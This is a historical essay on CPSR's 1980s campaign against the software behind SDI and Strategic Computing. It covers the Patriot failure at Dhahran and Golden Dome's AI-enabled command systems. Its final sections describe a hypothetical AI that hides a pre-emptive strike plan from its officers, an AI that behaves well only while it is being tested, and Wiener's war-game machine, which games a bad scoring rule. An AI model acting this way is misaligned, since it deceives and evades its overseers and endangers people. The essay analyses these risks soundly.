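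The computer scientists therefore had to persuade people in another way. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton argues that they described complex, faulty systems and appealed to common sense. Parnas's comparison with starting a car, for example, needs no degree to understand, because anyone can see why you might distrust a machine that has never run. This weakens Smith's claim that computer scientists should speak about reliability because they have special knowledge of it, since part of the argument's appeal was that ordinary people could judge it. But ordinary people still needed experts to tell them that professional programmers had the same trouble with software as everyone else.

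Computer scientists had also only recently gained the standing to make the argument. Slayton's *Arguments that Count* explains that scientific advisers in the 1950s knew missile defence would need fast computers but had no accepted way to analyse the risks of relying on them, and used physics to study the radars and missiles instead. Computer professionals did speak out against missile defence in the late 1960s, but others often dismissed them as pessimists, according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*. By the 1980s computing had become an established science with its own body of knowledge. Cimbala's (2014) *Review Essay (No. 21)*, discussing Slayton's book, notes that the Pentagon's first studies of Star Wars already treated software as the main computing problem. Critics who raised it were therefore questioning something officials had already admitted was difficult.

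Finn and DuPont explain CPSR's choice partly through Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1997), a history of computing in the Cold War. Edwards describes how military planners thought of the whole world as a system they could simulate and control with computers. He regards SDI and Strategic Computing as the culmination of research that began in the 1950s. CPSR answered this way of thinking by asking how people build real systems, with their bugs and errors. Planners could easily set aside a moral objection as somebody else's business, but it was clearly their job to consider whether a system would break down.

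Finn and DuPont also make the stronger claim that early CPSR was "substantivist", meaning that it thought technologies carry values of their own and shape the society that uses them. They think the group later became "instrumentalist" and treated technology as a neutral tool that can serve good or bad ends. The description of the early group fits Winograd's worries about research and Suchman's about the morality of weapons. It fits the group's public argument less well. Someone who objects only that the software is unreliable could accept the same weapon with better software, so the early group's published case was closer to the instrumentalist view than many of its members were.

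Slayton's study of the boycott, *Discursive Choices*, suggests that arguing as scientists both helped and limited the boycotters. They could challenge military research without seeming to leave their profession, but they had to keep within what their institutions expected scientists to say. CPSR had the same advantage while the government was planning weapons that depended on doubtful software, and met the same limit when the Cold War ended.

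### After the Cold War

In April 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe, from six minutes to midnight back to ten, and the next year back to seventeen. Fewer people now wanted to hear why computers might start a nuclear war. At CPSR's annual meeting in 1989, Winograd, then its president, asked members what the organisation should do next. According to Finn and DuPont, CPSR's leaders disagreed over whether to continue with risk and reliability, take up several new subjects, or close down.

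CPSR was also running out of money. Foundations had stopped supporting it, and it had trouble paying its staff. Its executive director, Gary Chapman, left to start a project on civilian technology policy, and CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately. Its paying membership fell from 3,100 in 1988-89 to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995.

In 1990 a new organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, rescued CPSR with $275,000 for work on civil liberties, the largest donation CPSR ever received. The foundation's founders included Mitch Kapor, who had made his fortune from the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. They wanted to protect free speech and privacy on computer networks. The next issue of CPSR's newsletter consisted mostly of the foundation's material and barely mentioned weapons.

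CPSR had come to civil liberties partly by accident. In the mid-1980s Chapman and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and were getting good articles on the subject. Some of the work used CPSR's old methods. When the FBI planned to expand its national crime database, CPSR argued that the system was unreliable and might identify innocent people as suspects, and also objected on privacy grounds. The FBI dropped a feature for tracking people who had not been charged with anything, and Eric Roberts, who succeeded Winograd as president, wrote that CPSR's report had received public credit for this.

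Several founders objected to the change of direction. At a leadership retreat in early 1991, Winograd complained that lawyers were producing most of the civil-liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". Ornstein could not see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to work on most of these problems. Both were applying Smith's old rule that computer professionals should speak about what they know. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR into a civil-liberties organisation and a "left-wing computer-professional community". Suchman wrote that people had long described the group's direction alternately as "drift" and "development".

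Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability. He thought it was a mistake to assume that world events had ended the need for it, since people still depended on computers in critical systems, particularly military ones. He was right about that dependence, but the work needed volunteers to read long planning documents, and a distant risk of software failure probably frightened people less than the prospect of nuclear war had.

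The technical strategy explains part of CPSR's decline. It had united people who agreed that the weapons were unreliable but didn't have to agree on anything else, so when the weapons became less urgent, they had no shared politics for deciding what to do next. Some new members shared the foundation's libertarian view of the internet, which was hard to reconcile with CPSR's work on community networks and the social effects of computing. But a moral campaign against nuclear weapons would also have lost much of its audience when the Cold War ended, and the loss of foundation money hurt CPSR regardless of the arguments it used.

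The new work was often effective. CPSR's Washington office, under Marc Rotenberg, lobbied officials directly, which the early group had avoided. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Rotenberg led and which became an important privacy group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's money had run out by then. CPSR kept losing members until it dissolved in 2013.

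## How the programmes and the predictions turned out

Strategic Computing and SDI ended within two months of each other in 1993. Strategic Computing had cost $1,000,417,775.68 by DARPA's accounts, according to Roland, and had not produced machine intelligence. SDI had cost more than twenty times as much, and no part of the shield was in service. The critics had given particular reasons for expecting both programmes to fail, but the failures alone do not show that those reasons were correct.

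### The vehicle, the cockpit and the naval headquarters

In its first demonstration, in May 1985, DARPA's driverless vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, slower than most people walk. The plan had called for speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. Good Science Project reports that the vehicle's vision system steered for 85 percent of the distance. For the rest, the vehicle relied on a stored estimate of where the road went, because it was moving faster than it could process the images.

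The Autonomous Land Vehicle improved quickly. By 1987 it had reached 20 kilometres an hour on a road with junctions and some obstacles, and that summer it drove across country, around gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route its software had planned. But its builders at the aerospace company Martin Marietta found that a change in light or shadows could make it behave quite differently from one day to the next. They began to fear that they would need a separate vision program for each set of conditions. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park.

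This is close to what CPSR had predicted. The engineers kept meeting situations their programs did not cover, and they had a strong incentive to cover only the ones in the next demonstration. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told DARPA that the project was "too much demo-driven". The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

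Carnegie Mellon carried on with its own vehicles, called NavLab. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, trained a neural network to steer instead of writing rules for recognising a road. He showed it about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads together with the correct steering, and the network adjusted itself until its steering matched. In 1995 a later system, which combined this approach with a simpler model of the road, steered a NavLab for 98 percent of a trip across the United States. It failed on new asphalt in Kansas, at night and without painted lines.

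The pilot's associate got less far. In a March 1988 simulation it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission and advised the pilot on how to escape an attack, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. Its planners expected faster computers to solve that, and computers did get faster. But the planners had not expected the associate's five expert systems, each with its own objective, to sometimes give the pilot conflicting advice. The engineers partly fixed this, but the associate still could not recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would leave the aircraft involved.

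By about 1991 it was clear that the associate would not go into service. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, who managed the project for the Air Force, wrote that year that it had often needed technology that did not exist, including methods for checking expert systems. Parnas had raised the same problem in 1985, when he complained that nobody could tell when such a program would fail.

The Navy's systems did better. DARPA's contractors set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. It received the same live data as the headquarters but was isolated so that a mistake could not affect real operations. Navy officers tried each version and told the programmers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours, and the first of its expert systems went into regular use.

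DARPA was right that expert systems could help a commander, and anyone who took CPSR to mean that they would be useless in the armed forces was wrong. But the Navy succeeded because it had the conditions that Parnas thought software needed: real data, months of use and constant correction. Its success was also in planning, where an officer could read the result and reject it. The shipboard version, which was closer to the battle manager of the 1983 plan, could not yet keep up with events in real time when the Navy took it to sea in 1986.

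### What a billion dollars bought

Roland wrote his history with Philip Shiman on a commission from DARPA, which withdrew its support before they finished. He concluded that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Many of the parts worked, but DARPA did not combine the chips, computers and software in the vehicle and the cockpit as it had planned. By the end, DARPA had stopped pursuing machine intelligence and turned to fast computers for scientific problems.

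Strategic Computing produced useful technology. It helped make computers with very many processors practical, although they remained hard to program. Researchers met or exceeded the 1983 goals for speech recognition and for understanding written English. A scheduling program called DART, which planned the loading of military transport, is said to have saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to pay for all of the programme's spending on AI, but Roland had this claim from hearsay and gives no calculation for it. The most disappointing technologies were expert systems and machine vision, which the most ambitious applications depended on.

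Robert Cooper promised Congress a 10,000-fold gain in capability, which implied computers running about 400 billion instructions a second. DARPA later aimed for a trillion operations a second, and Roland reported in 2002 that the goal had been reached. Instructions and operations are not quite the same measure, but Cooper's hardware forecast was about right. He was wrong to think common sense would follow from the speed, and CPSR had said at the time that it would not.

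CPSR's fears about the programme's purpose proved less accurate. Roland found no evidence of the suspected link with SDI, which in fact reduced the programme's funding. When Congress imposed automatic budget cuts in the mid-1980s, Reagan protected SDI, so programmes like Strategic Computing took larger cuts. DARPA also never produced the autonomous weapons that CPSR had warned about. CPSR deserves some credit for predicting that the technology would not work, but the danger from this particular programme was smaller than the campaign suggested.

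### Why nobody built the shield

SDI would probably have ended without a shield even if its software had been easy to write. The early plans relied heavily on lasers and particle beams. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society found that these weapons needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality, and that it would take a decade or longer just to learn whether they were feasible. SDIO therefore turned to interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it.

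Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth, so most of them are out of range when the missiles rise. This makes them an expensive defence, regardless of the software. If one interceptor in twenty were within range of a Soviet missile field, to use an invented figure, the United States would need 20,000 in orbit to get 1,000 shots. If the Soviet Union then added 100 missiles to the same field, the United States would need 2,000 more interceptors to keep up. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, had said in 1985 that a defence was worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than adding missiles to beat it.

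As the threat changed, President George H. W. Bush reduced SDI's goal in January 1991 to stopping a limited attack of up to about 200 warheads. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. In May 1993 President Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced the end of the Star Wars era. He renamed SDIO and gave it a more modest job, focused mostly on shorter-range missiles.

Software was a reason for doubt throughout, and opponents in Congress could quote the Office of Technology Assessment's warning of a catastrophic failure. But nobody finished the battle-management software, so whether it would have worked was never tested. Parnas's prediction that nobody would build "this thing" came true, but this is weak evidence for his argument about software, because someone could have made the same prediction from the physics and the price alone. The Eastport panel's forecast that suitable technology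 was only several years away is also untested.

The Pentagon's other large programs give some indirect evidence. In June 1992 GAO reported that an upgrade to the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre, one of the Heritage Foundation's examples of large military software, would arrive eight years late. It found the same faults across the Pentagon's critical systems, including badly defined or changing requirements and tests based on inaccurate models. The armed forces could run huge programs but had great trouble changing them. A missile defence would have needed changing whenever the other side introduced a new missile.

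### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

When a Patriot radar first detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed to predict where it will be a moment later. The radar then searches only that area, called the range gate. If the object turns up there, the system treats it as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the radar finds nothing and the system drops the target.

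The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so to get seconds, the program had to multiply the count by one tenth. In binary arithmetic, one tenth is an endless fraction, like one third in decimals. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth that passed. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths:

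3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

At the speed GAO's figures imply for a Scud, about 2,000 metres a second, the missile travels almost 700 metres in that time.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width, so the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

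Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained in 1992 how a partial repair had made the Patriot's timing error dangerous. The program subtracted one time reading from another, so an error that affected every reading equally should have mostly cancelled out. But programmers had earlier added a more accurate conversion to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles, and had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The program was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors did not cancel.

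Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours at a time. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office learned from Israeli data that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. It wrote a correction within days. On 21 February it warned the batteries about "very long run times" but did not say how long, because it assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack.

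Parnas had described much of this. The programmers had made a reasonable assumption about how people would use the system, but it proved false in war. They learned of the fault from use in the field and repaired it there, as Parnas said armed forces normally do. They changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict. Repairing this fault took 15 days, but a defence against a nuclear attack would have had half an hour.

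One battery's failure cannot show how often a different and much larger system would fail, though. An ordinary endurance test would have exposed the fault, which came from neither Iraqi countermeasures nor any deep limit of computing. The Army ran such a test after the war, and a defender of SDI could fairly answer that a programme with more money and time would have run it beforehand. The way the fault spread is still relevant to SDI. Every battery with that software had the same clock, so any battery left on for 100 hours would have failed in the same way. The Eastport panel hoped to avoid this kind of shared failure by buying from several vendors.

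### The defence the United States has now

The United States now has a defence against long-range missiles, but it is far smaller than the one Reagan proposed. Its 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, are meant to stop a few warheads from a country like North Korea. Since 1999 the interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their intercept tests. They missed in 2013, but the next four tests, from 2014 to 2023, succeeded.

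A system that failed half the time would still pass four tests in a row about once in sixteen tries, so the four successes are encouraging but not conclusive. The testers also knew what they would be shooting at. Commanders can compensate for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each warhead, which works well if the misses are independent but poorly if all the interceptors go for the same decoy.

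In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit as well as on the ground. The Pentagon wants a first version by the summer of 2028 and the whole system by 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's independent estimate is $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Senators drafting the 2027 defence budget pointed out the gap and asked for another independent estimate.

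According to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*, the first version of Golden Dome is meant to deter a strike aimed at killing American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation. This is much closer to what SDI's defenders called a useful partial defence than to the goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

Guetlein has made the command software his first priority and calls it the project's "secret sauce". It is supposed to sit on top of the armed forces' existing command systems as a "glue layer", a phrase quoted in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*. Nine companies are guiding its development. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible* compares it with an earlier Pentagon effort to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. That effort has proved difficult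 and is still unfinished.

The first two large tests of Golden Dome, one of them in June 2026 at White Sands in New Mexico, mainly tested this software. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), they checked new links between sensors and weapons over the longest distances the Pentagon had tried, and later tests are to be "bigger and more complex" if Congress provides the money. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the command system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. Testing the command software this early is better than leaving battle management until last, as SDIO's contractors did. But outsiders cannot judge the results without knowing what the system had to do to pass, and the Pentagon has released almost no details of the tests.

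The Pentagon plans to use AI in Golden Dome. Slides from a meeting with industry, obtained by Defense One (2025), included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon was looking in September 2026 for AI that could help identify threats and reduce the confusion of missile defence. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, wants all battle management to be autonomous because the timelines are so short, according to Sherman (2025) in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*. Guetlein describes a more gradual approach, in which command can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat speeds up.

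### Who is making the 1985 arguments now

The public dispute over Golden Dome has been mostly about money and physics. The American Physical Society returned to missile defence in 2025 and found that decoys remained an unsolved problem in midcourse and that interceptors would struggle to reach a missile during its boost phase. Computer scientists have not organised a campaign like CPSR's. They also have less information to work with, because the Pentagon has not disclosed the design, whereas Parnas and his opponents could argue over published studies.

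Bharath Gopalaswamy and Daniel Dant, who work in the defence industry, make some of the old arguments again, even though they call Golden Dome "the right program" and want it to succeed. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), they argue that the government has been buying sensors and weapons without the decision-making needed to connect them. They searched the contracts awarded so far for a rule for assigning interceptors to missiles, a model for rehearsing it, or a test to prove it, and found none. Twelve companies already have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype interceptors for orbit.

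SDI's first planners had warned against this order of work, weapons first and software afterwards. The evidence is not conclusive, because the search would miss a secret contract and the nine companies working on the command network may be writing the rule. But it is odd that the search did not find it a year and a half before the first version is due.

The two authors also ask who would decide that the threat had sped up enough for Guetlein's system to become more automatic, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. Officers could answer the first question by writing rules in advance. The second is harder because an enemy might want the system on automatic to fool it, or might want it off. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns more generally that software in military space systems now carries out important decisions before any accountable person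 can reconstruct them.

### Common sense, programming and proof in 2026

Three of the critics' technical premises have not lasted. CPSR wrote in 1984 that expert systems had less common sense than a small child. The AI models of late 2026 have a great deal of it. If you tell one that the bridge on its route has collapsed, it will suggest another way round, and if you ask whether there is water in the refrigerator, it will infer that you may be thirsty. The models learned the necessary background knowledge from enormous amounts of text rather than from hand-written rules, much as Pomerleau's network learned to steer from pictures. CPSR correctly expected that people would not manage to list common sense as rules, but it mistakenly concluded that machines would therefore have to do without it.

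In the moon alarm of 1960, one of CPSR's own examples, officers doubted the warning because Khrushchev was visiting New York. A modern model with access to the news could make the same connection, and might make it faster than a tired officer at night. The 1984 article's argument that a machine cannot recognise when an alarm makes no sense therefore no longer works.

Its recommendation, to keep AI away from decisions that could have devastating consequences, can be defended on other grounds. The training data of a model that learns from examples includes many examples of collapsed bridges but none of nuclear war, so the model's behaviour in ordinary life is limited evidence of how it would behave in a nuclear war. Engineers also cannot look for missing cases by reading the model's rules, as they could at least try to do with an expert system, because its knowledge is spread over billions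 of numbers. But this objection is weaker than the original, because it rests on people not knowing how often the machine would be wrong, and they do not know how often the president would be wrong either.

Parnas's doubts about automatic programming also look less justified now. AI models write working programs from descriptions in ordinary English, often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and write most of the code at the companies that develop them. But he had said only that 20 years of research would not let him build the SDI software, and no such tools existed in 2005.

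With these tools, the amount of code a missile defence needs is no longer a good reason to think the defence impossible. His point about repair is also weaker. A model could probably find the Patriot's clock fault in minutes, and could conceivably correct a program in the middle of a half-hour attack. It doesn't follow that anyone should let it, because the Patriot's fault became dangerous through an incomplete correction, and a correction made during a nuclear attack would go into use without any trials.

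In 1985 researchers considered a 500-line program large to prove correct. In 2009 an Australian team led by Gerwin Klein proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. A computer checked every step, which answers Parnas's worry that nobody would read a very long proof carefully. AI can now write such machine-checked proofs too, so the years of expert labour they used to take are much less of an obstacle. A proof for millions of lines would still be a huge undertaking, but critics should not rely on the old limit on size.

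The Patriot failure at Dhahran illustrates what this progress would achieve. If the specification had required the range gate to be accurate however long the system had been running, anyone trying to prove that the program met it would have failed, and would have found the clock error in the process. But if the specification had required accuracy, within some tolerance, only for runs of up to eight hours, because the designers expected the battery to move after that, the proof could have succeeded and the soldiers would still have died.

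### An enemy who can still change the problem

Parnas's remaining premises were about the war, and AI has changed them much less. Someone still has to know how a warhead will differ from a decoy. Sensors are better than in 1985, and the United States has watched many more foreign missile tests, so it can describe existing weapons more fully. But it cannot describe a decoy that an enemy is saving for the attack. An AI model could invent thousands of possible decoys to train the software, a real improvement on a list drawn up by hand, but the enemy can also use AI to look for a decoy that is not among them.

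Learning systems also have a weakness that a 1985 program would not have had, which gives an enemy a new way to fool the defence. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a neural network confidently misidentify it. An enemy might find this hard to exploit, because it would have to produce the effect in a real sensor from a real object in space, without having the American software to practise on.

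Iraqi engineers had modified their Scuds to fly farther, and many of the missiles broke up on the way down. Debris fell alongside the warheads and acted as unintended decoys, making the warheads harder for the Patriots to hit.

The record of realistic trials since 1985 is more mixed than either side might have guessed. Defences against shorter-range weapons have now had many such trials. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that American warships in the Red Sea defeated hundreds of Houthi drones. They also recommend Israel's civil warning system as a model, because it can sound an alarm within seconds without a human decision, using rules that officials wrote in advance and practised against thousands of real launches. Use and correction have given people reasonable grounds for trusting such systems, as Parnas would have expected.

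That experience does not simply carry over to a large nuclear attack, which has never happened. The interceptors would be different, the attack would be bigger, and the opponent would have studied all of those smaller battles. The formula for counting trials gives the same result for Golden Dome as it did for SDI, because there has still been no full rehearsal.

So Parnas's main conclusion, that nobody would have good grounds for trusting a shield enough to give up retaliation, does not depend on the premises that have proved false. Even if he had a flawless programmer that worked in seconds and a proof checker that could handle programs of any size, he would still have to tell them what the enemy was going to do. His broader forecasts, and CPSR's claims about what machines could never understand, did depend on those premises and should be rejected too.

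The conclusion also applies to less than it once did. Golden Dome's first version is supposed to stop a few missiles from a weaker country while the United States keeps its own nuclear forces. That job involves fewer kinds of missile to describe, and a full-size rehearsal is conceivable. A failure would leave the country no worse protected than it is today, unless its leaders had taken greater risks because they trusted the system.

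## How near the critics came to later worries about AI

CPSR and Parnas, like many people who now write about the risks of advanced AI, wanted to keep computers from making decisions that could kill millions of people. In that respect, their campaign in the 1980s can be seen as an early version of the later one. But CPSR and Parnas were afraid that the machines would fail, while many of the later writers are afraid of a machine that is extremely good at what it does.

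### Three ways for a machine to be dangerous

The simplest danger is a malfunction, in which a system fails to do what its makers intended. Engineers designed the Patriot battery at Dhahran to track Scuds, but a clock error kept it from tracking one.

A system with a wrong specification does the wrong thing even when it works as specified. If its makers define an attack as many strong radar echoes from beyond the horizon, the moon counts as an attack, even though no part of the system has broken.

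Many later writers on AI worry that a capable system could pursue a goal its operators do not want, and plan well enough to reach it. Suppose a government tells such a system to minimize the number of enemy warheads that land on its territory. The system might work out that the surest way is to destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos in peacetime. It might also work out that the government's officers would stop it if they knew, and so hide the plan from them.

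Unwanted goals can start from a wrong specification, as in this example. But a program that mistakes the moon for missiles repeats the error every time, and officers can switch it off once they notice. The planning system searches for steps that nobody listed, including steps that keep the officers from noticing.

Better engineering makes malfunctions rarer but does not correct a wrong specification. It can also make unwanted goals more dangerous, because a system that planned poorly would not have reached the silos.

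### Where the critics' examples belong

The false alarms that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman listed in Computers and People include one caused by a malfunction (a failing chip) and two caused by wrong specifications (the moonrise and a flock of geese). They added that the designers had deliberately made the warning systems oversensitive. That is sensible if people check each alarm, since a missed attack would be worse than a false alarm, but it becomes a bad specification if a machine acts on the alarm.

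Parnas wrote mostly about malfunctions, but he also warned that a specification for the SDI software "might be wrong or incomplete". His complaint about rule-based programs, "whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict", could pass for a modern warning about AI. But he expected an unpredictable program to fail at some unknown moment, and did not suggest that it might succeed at something nobody wanted.

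Jon Jacky came closer to later worries about AI in March 1987, when he posted a comment to RISKS Digest, Peter Neumann's online forum, about a magazine's cover story on smart weapons. He sorted the weapons by how much they left to the soldier. With a laser-guided bomb, a soldier picks the target and guides the bomb all the way. A "fire and forget" missile guides itself to a target that a soldier has picked. An autonomous weapon picks the target itself, and Jacky had "a lot of trouble" with that.

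One such weapon, called SADARM, would float down on a small parachute, scan the ground for the "telltale signatures" of self-propelled guns, and fire a metal slug into the roof of whatever matched. Jacky asked what those signatures were, and whether such a weapon could really tell tanks from trucks and jeeps. If it hit a truck that matched the signatures, its designers would have specified the target badly. He also complained that the magazine had set one expert's opinion against another's when someone could design tests to settle the question. By "autonomous" he meant that the weapon chose its target, and he did not discuss weapons with purposes of their own in his post.

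CPSR's members considered the possibility of a competent machine on one occasion. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman took Cooper's remark about preventing a president's mistakes as a sign that he believed computers "could be competent to take over critical decisions". They acknowledged that the science might have advanced further than laypeople realised, but thought the sceptics were right. They did not ask what would happen if Cooper were right.

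### What they shared with later writers

The critics and the later writers agree on much about how people come to depend on machines they should not trust. One reason is competition. According to the magazine story that Jacky discussed, West Germany had the lowest birth rate in the world, and its pool of draftees would shrink by nearly half by 1994. It was not politically feasible for an American president to bring back the draft. NATO therefore had to make up in technology what it lacked in soldiers, and former Defense Secretary Harold Brown said, "We don't have much choice." *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, makes a similar point about AI developers, using a mathematical model in which rival teams are tempted to skimp on safety to finish first.

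Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought the arms race had created much of the problem DARPA was offering to solve. Faster computers would give the other side a reason to speed up too. People had caught the false alarms because there had "always been enough time for them to intervene". Writers on AI risk often worry about losing that time too, because a system that thinks much faster than people do could act before anyone understood what it was doing.

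Both groups also complain that people have more confidence in computer systems than the evidence justifies. CPSR blamed this partly on words like "reasoning", which made programs sound more capable than they were. Many later writers accept that the systems are capable but complain that developers cannot show that the systems are safe.

Parnas came closest when he argued that trial and error could not make the SDI software reliable, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to get a dangerously intelligent machine right on the "first critical try", because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from it. Both arguments depend on the harm being irreversible, and both men held that tests in safe conditions reveal little about how a system will behave in the conditions that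 matter.

They differ over why the tests mislead. In Parnas's argument, an intelligent enemy, the Soviet Union, looks for the case that the testers missed. If the system under test has unwanted goals, it can itself be the enemy. It might recognise a test, behave well until it ends, and then do something else. Parnas had most of what he needed to make this second argument, including an opponent who could study the tests and plan around them. But he would also have had to believe that a program could be that opponent, and he thought the programs of his day could barely manage their obvious cases.

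### Wiener's war game and Good's last invention

Other people had believed it long before. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician after whom CPSR named its award, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the idea that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. A program had already learned to beat its author at draughts. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

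He applied this to a machine that learns military strategy by playing war games. If the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, he wrote, the machine may find a policy that wins a "nominal victory on points" but destroys the country.

For example, suppose the game gives ten points for each enemy city destroyed and takes away five for each city lost. A plan that destroys 40 enemy cities and loses 60 scores 400 minus 300, or 100 points. Peace scores zero, so the machine recommends war. A weaker machine might find only plans that destroy 20 cities and lose 60, which score minus 100, so it would recommend peace. Both machines use the same bad rules, which become dangerous only when a machine plays well enough to find a war plan that scores above zero.

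Wiener compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water for him and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. The post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, quotes both passages and remarks on the "strong overlap" with the forum's themes.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,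 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good reduced the danger to this one condition and did not explain how to meet it. He was mostly in favour of the machine, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building it early.

There is little sign that CPSR's members discussed any of this. They knew of Wiener, but the award they gave in his name honoured social responsibility, and his refusal to help the military suited their campaign better than his thoughts on learning machines did. Joseph Weizenbaum, who spoke at CPSR's MIT debate, quoted Wiener's 1960 essay in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where it warns that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it was too late to matter. He used the warning to criticise large programs that nobody understood any longer, which is closer to Parnas's complaint than to Good's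 intelligence explosion.

The four-page 1985 assessment of Strategic Computing cites DARPA's plan, a trade newspaper, a Senate report and a physicians' newsletter. RISKS Digest's *RISKS-1.46* (1986) lists the contents of the forum's first six months, when critics and defenders of SDI argued about it repeatedly. Neither Wiener nor Good appears in the headings. This is weak evidence that the critics did not draw on them, since a four-page article has no room for history and a heading gives only the subject of a message.

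A few headings show people objecting to machines that work, such as Jeffrey Mogul's "Why I'm against even a reliable SDI". Chomsky had made a similar objection in 1969, arguing that a working shield might make a government reckless. The danger he described, though, comes from what the government decides to do with the shield.

### Why the critics left it out

The expert systems of the day gave people little reason to fear a clever machine. *Mind Games*, Tom Athanasiou's essay in the dissident San Francisco magazine Processed World, looks at PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists that enthusiasts always cited as a success. People had found the molybdenum deposit that the program was credited with discovering, and the program later found more ore. A Silicon Valley programmer told Athanasiou that most existing AI programs didn't work.

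Someone in 1985 could think about more capable machines despite the limits of existing ones. Wiener had done so with only a draughts program to go on, and Good had done so when computers were far weaker than in 1985. Edmund Berkeley, who edited the magazine that reprinted CPSR's assessment, wrote in the same issue that artificial and real intelligence differed mainly in degree and that time would close the gap. But CPSR was responding to a particular plan with a budget and a timetable, and the programs in that plan were weak.

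Its case also depended on making AI sound less impressive. Athanasiou quotes the critics of Strategic Computing as writing that AI systems are "no different than other computer systems" in their fundamental limitations. Parnas compared artificial intelligence to artificial flowers, which look like real ones from a distance but are quite different close up. A campaigner telling a senator that the software could not recognise the moon would find it awkward to warn that it might one day outwit military commanders. That warning might even have helped DARPA, which was telling Congress how powerful its computers would be.

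CPSR could still have made both arguments, and tactics alone probably don't explain why it didn't. Winograd and Suchman wrote equally sceptical books for academic readers, whom they had no need to warn about DARPA's promises, so they seem to have believed what they said about the limits of machines.

Anyone who expected nuclear war within a decade also had enough to worry about without a second threat to human survival. In a note inviting articles on computers and nuclear weapons, Berkeley wrote that after such a war there would be "zero computer field and zero people".

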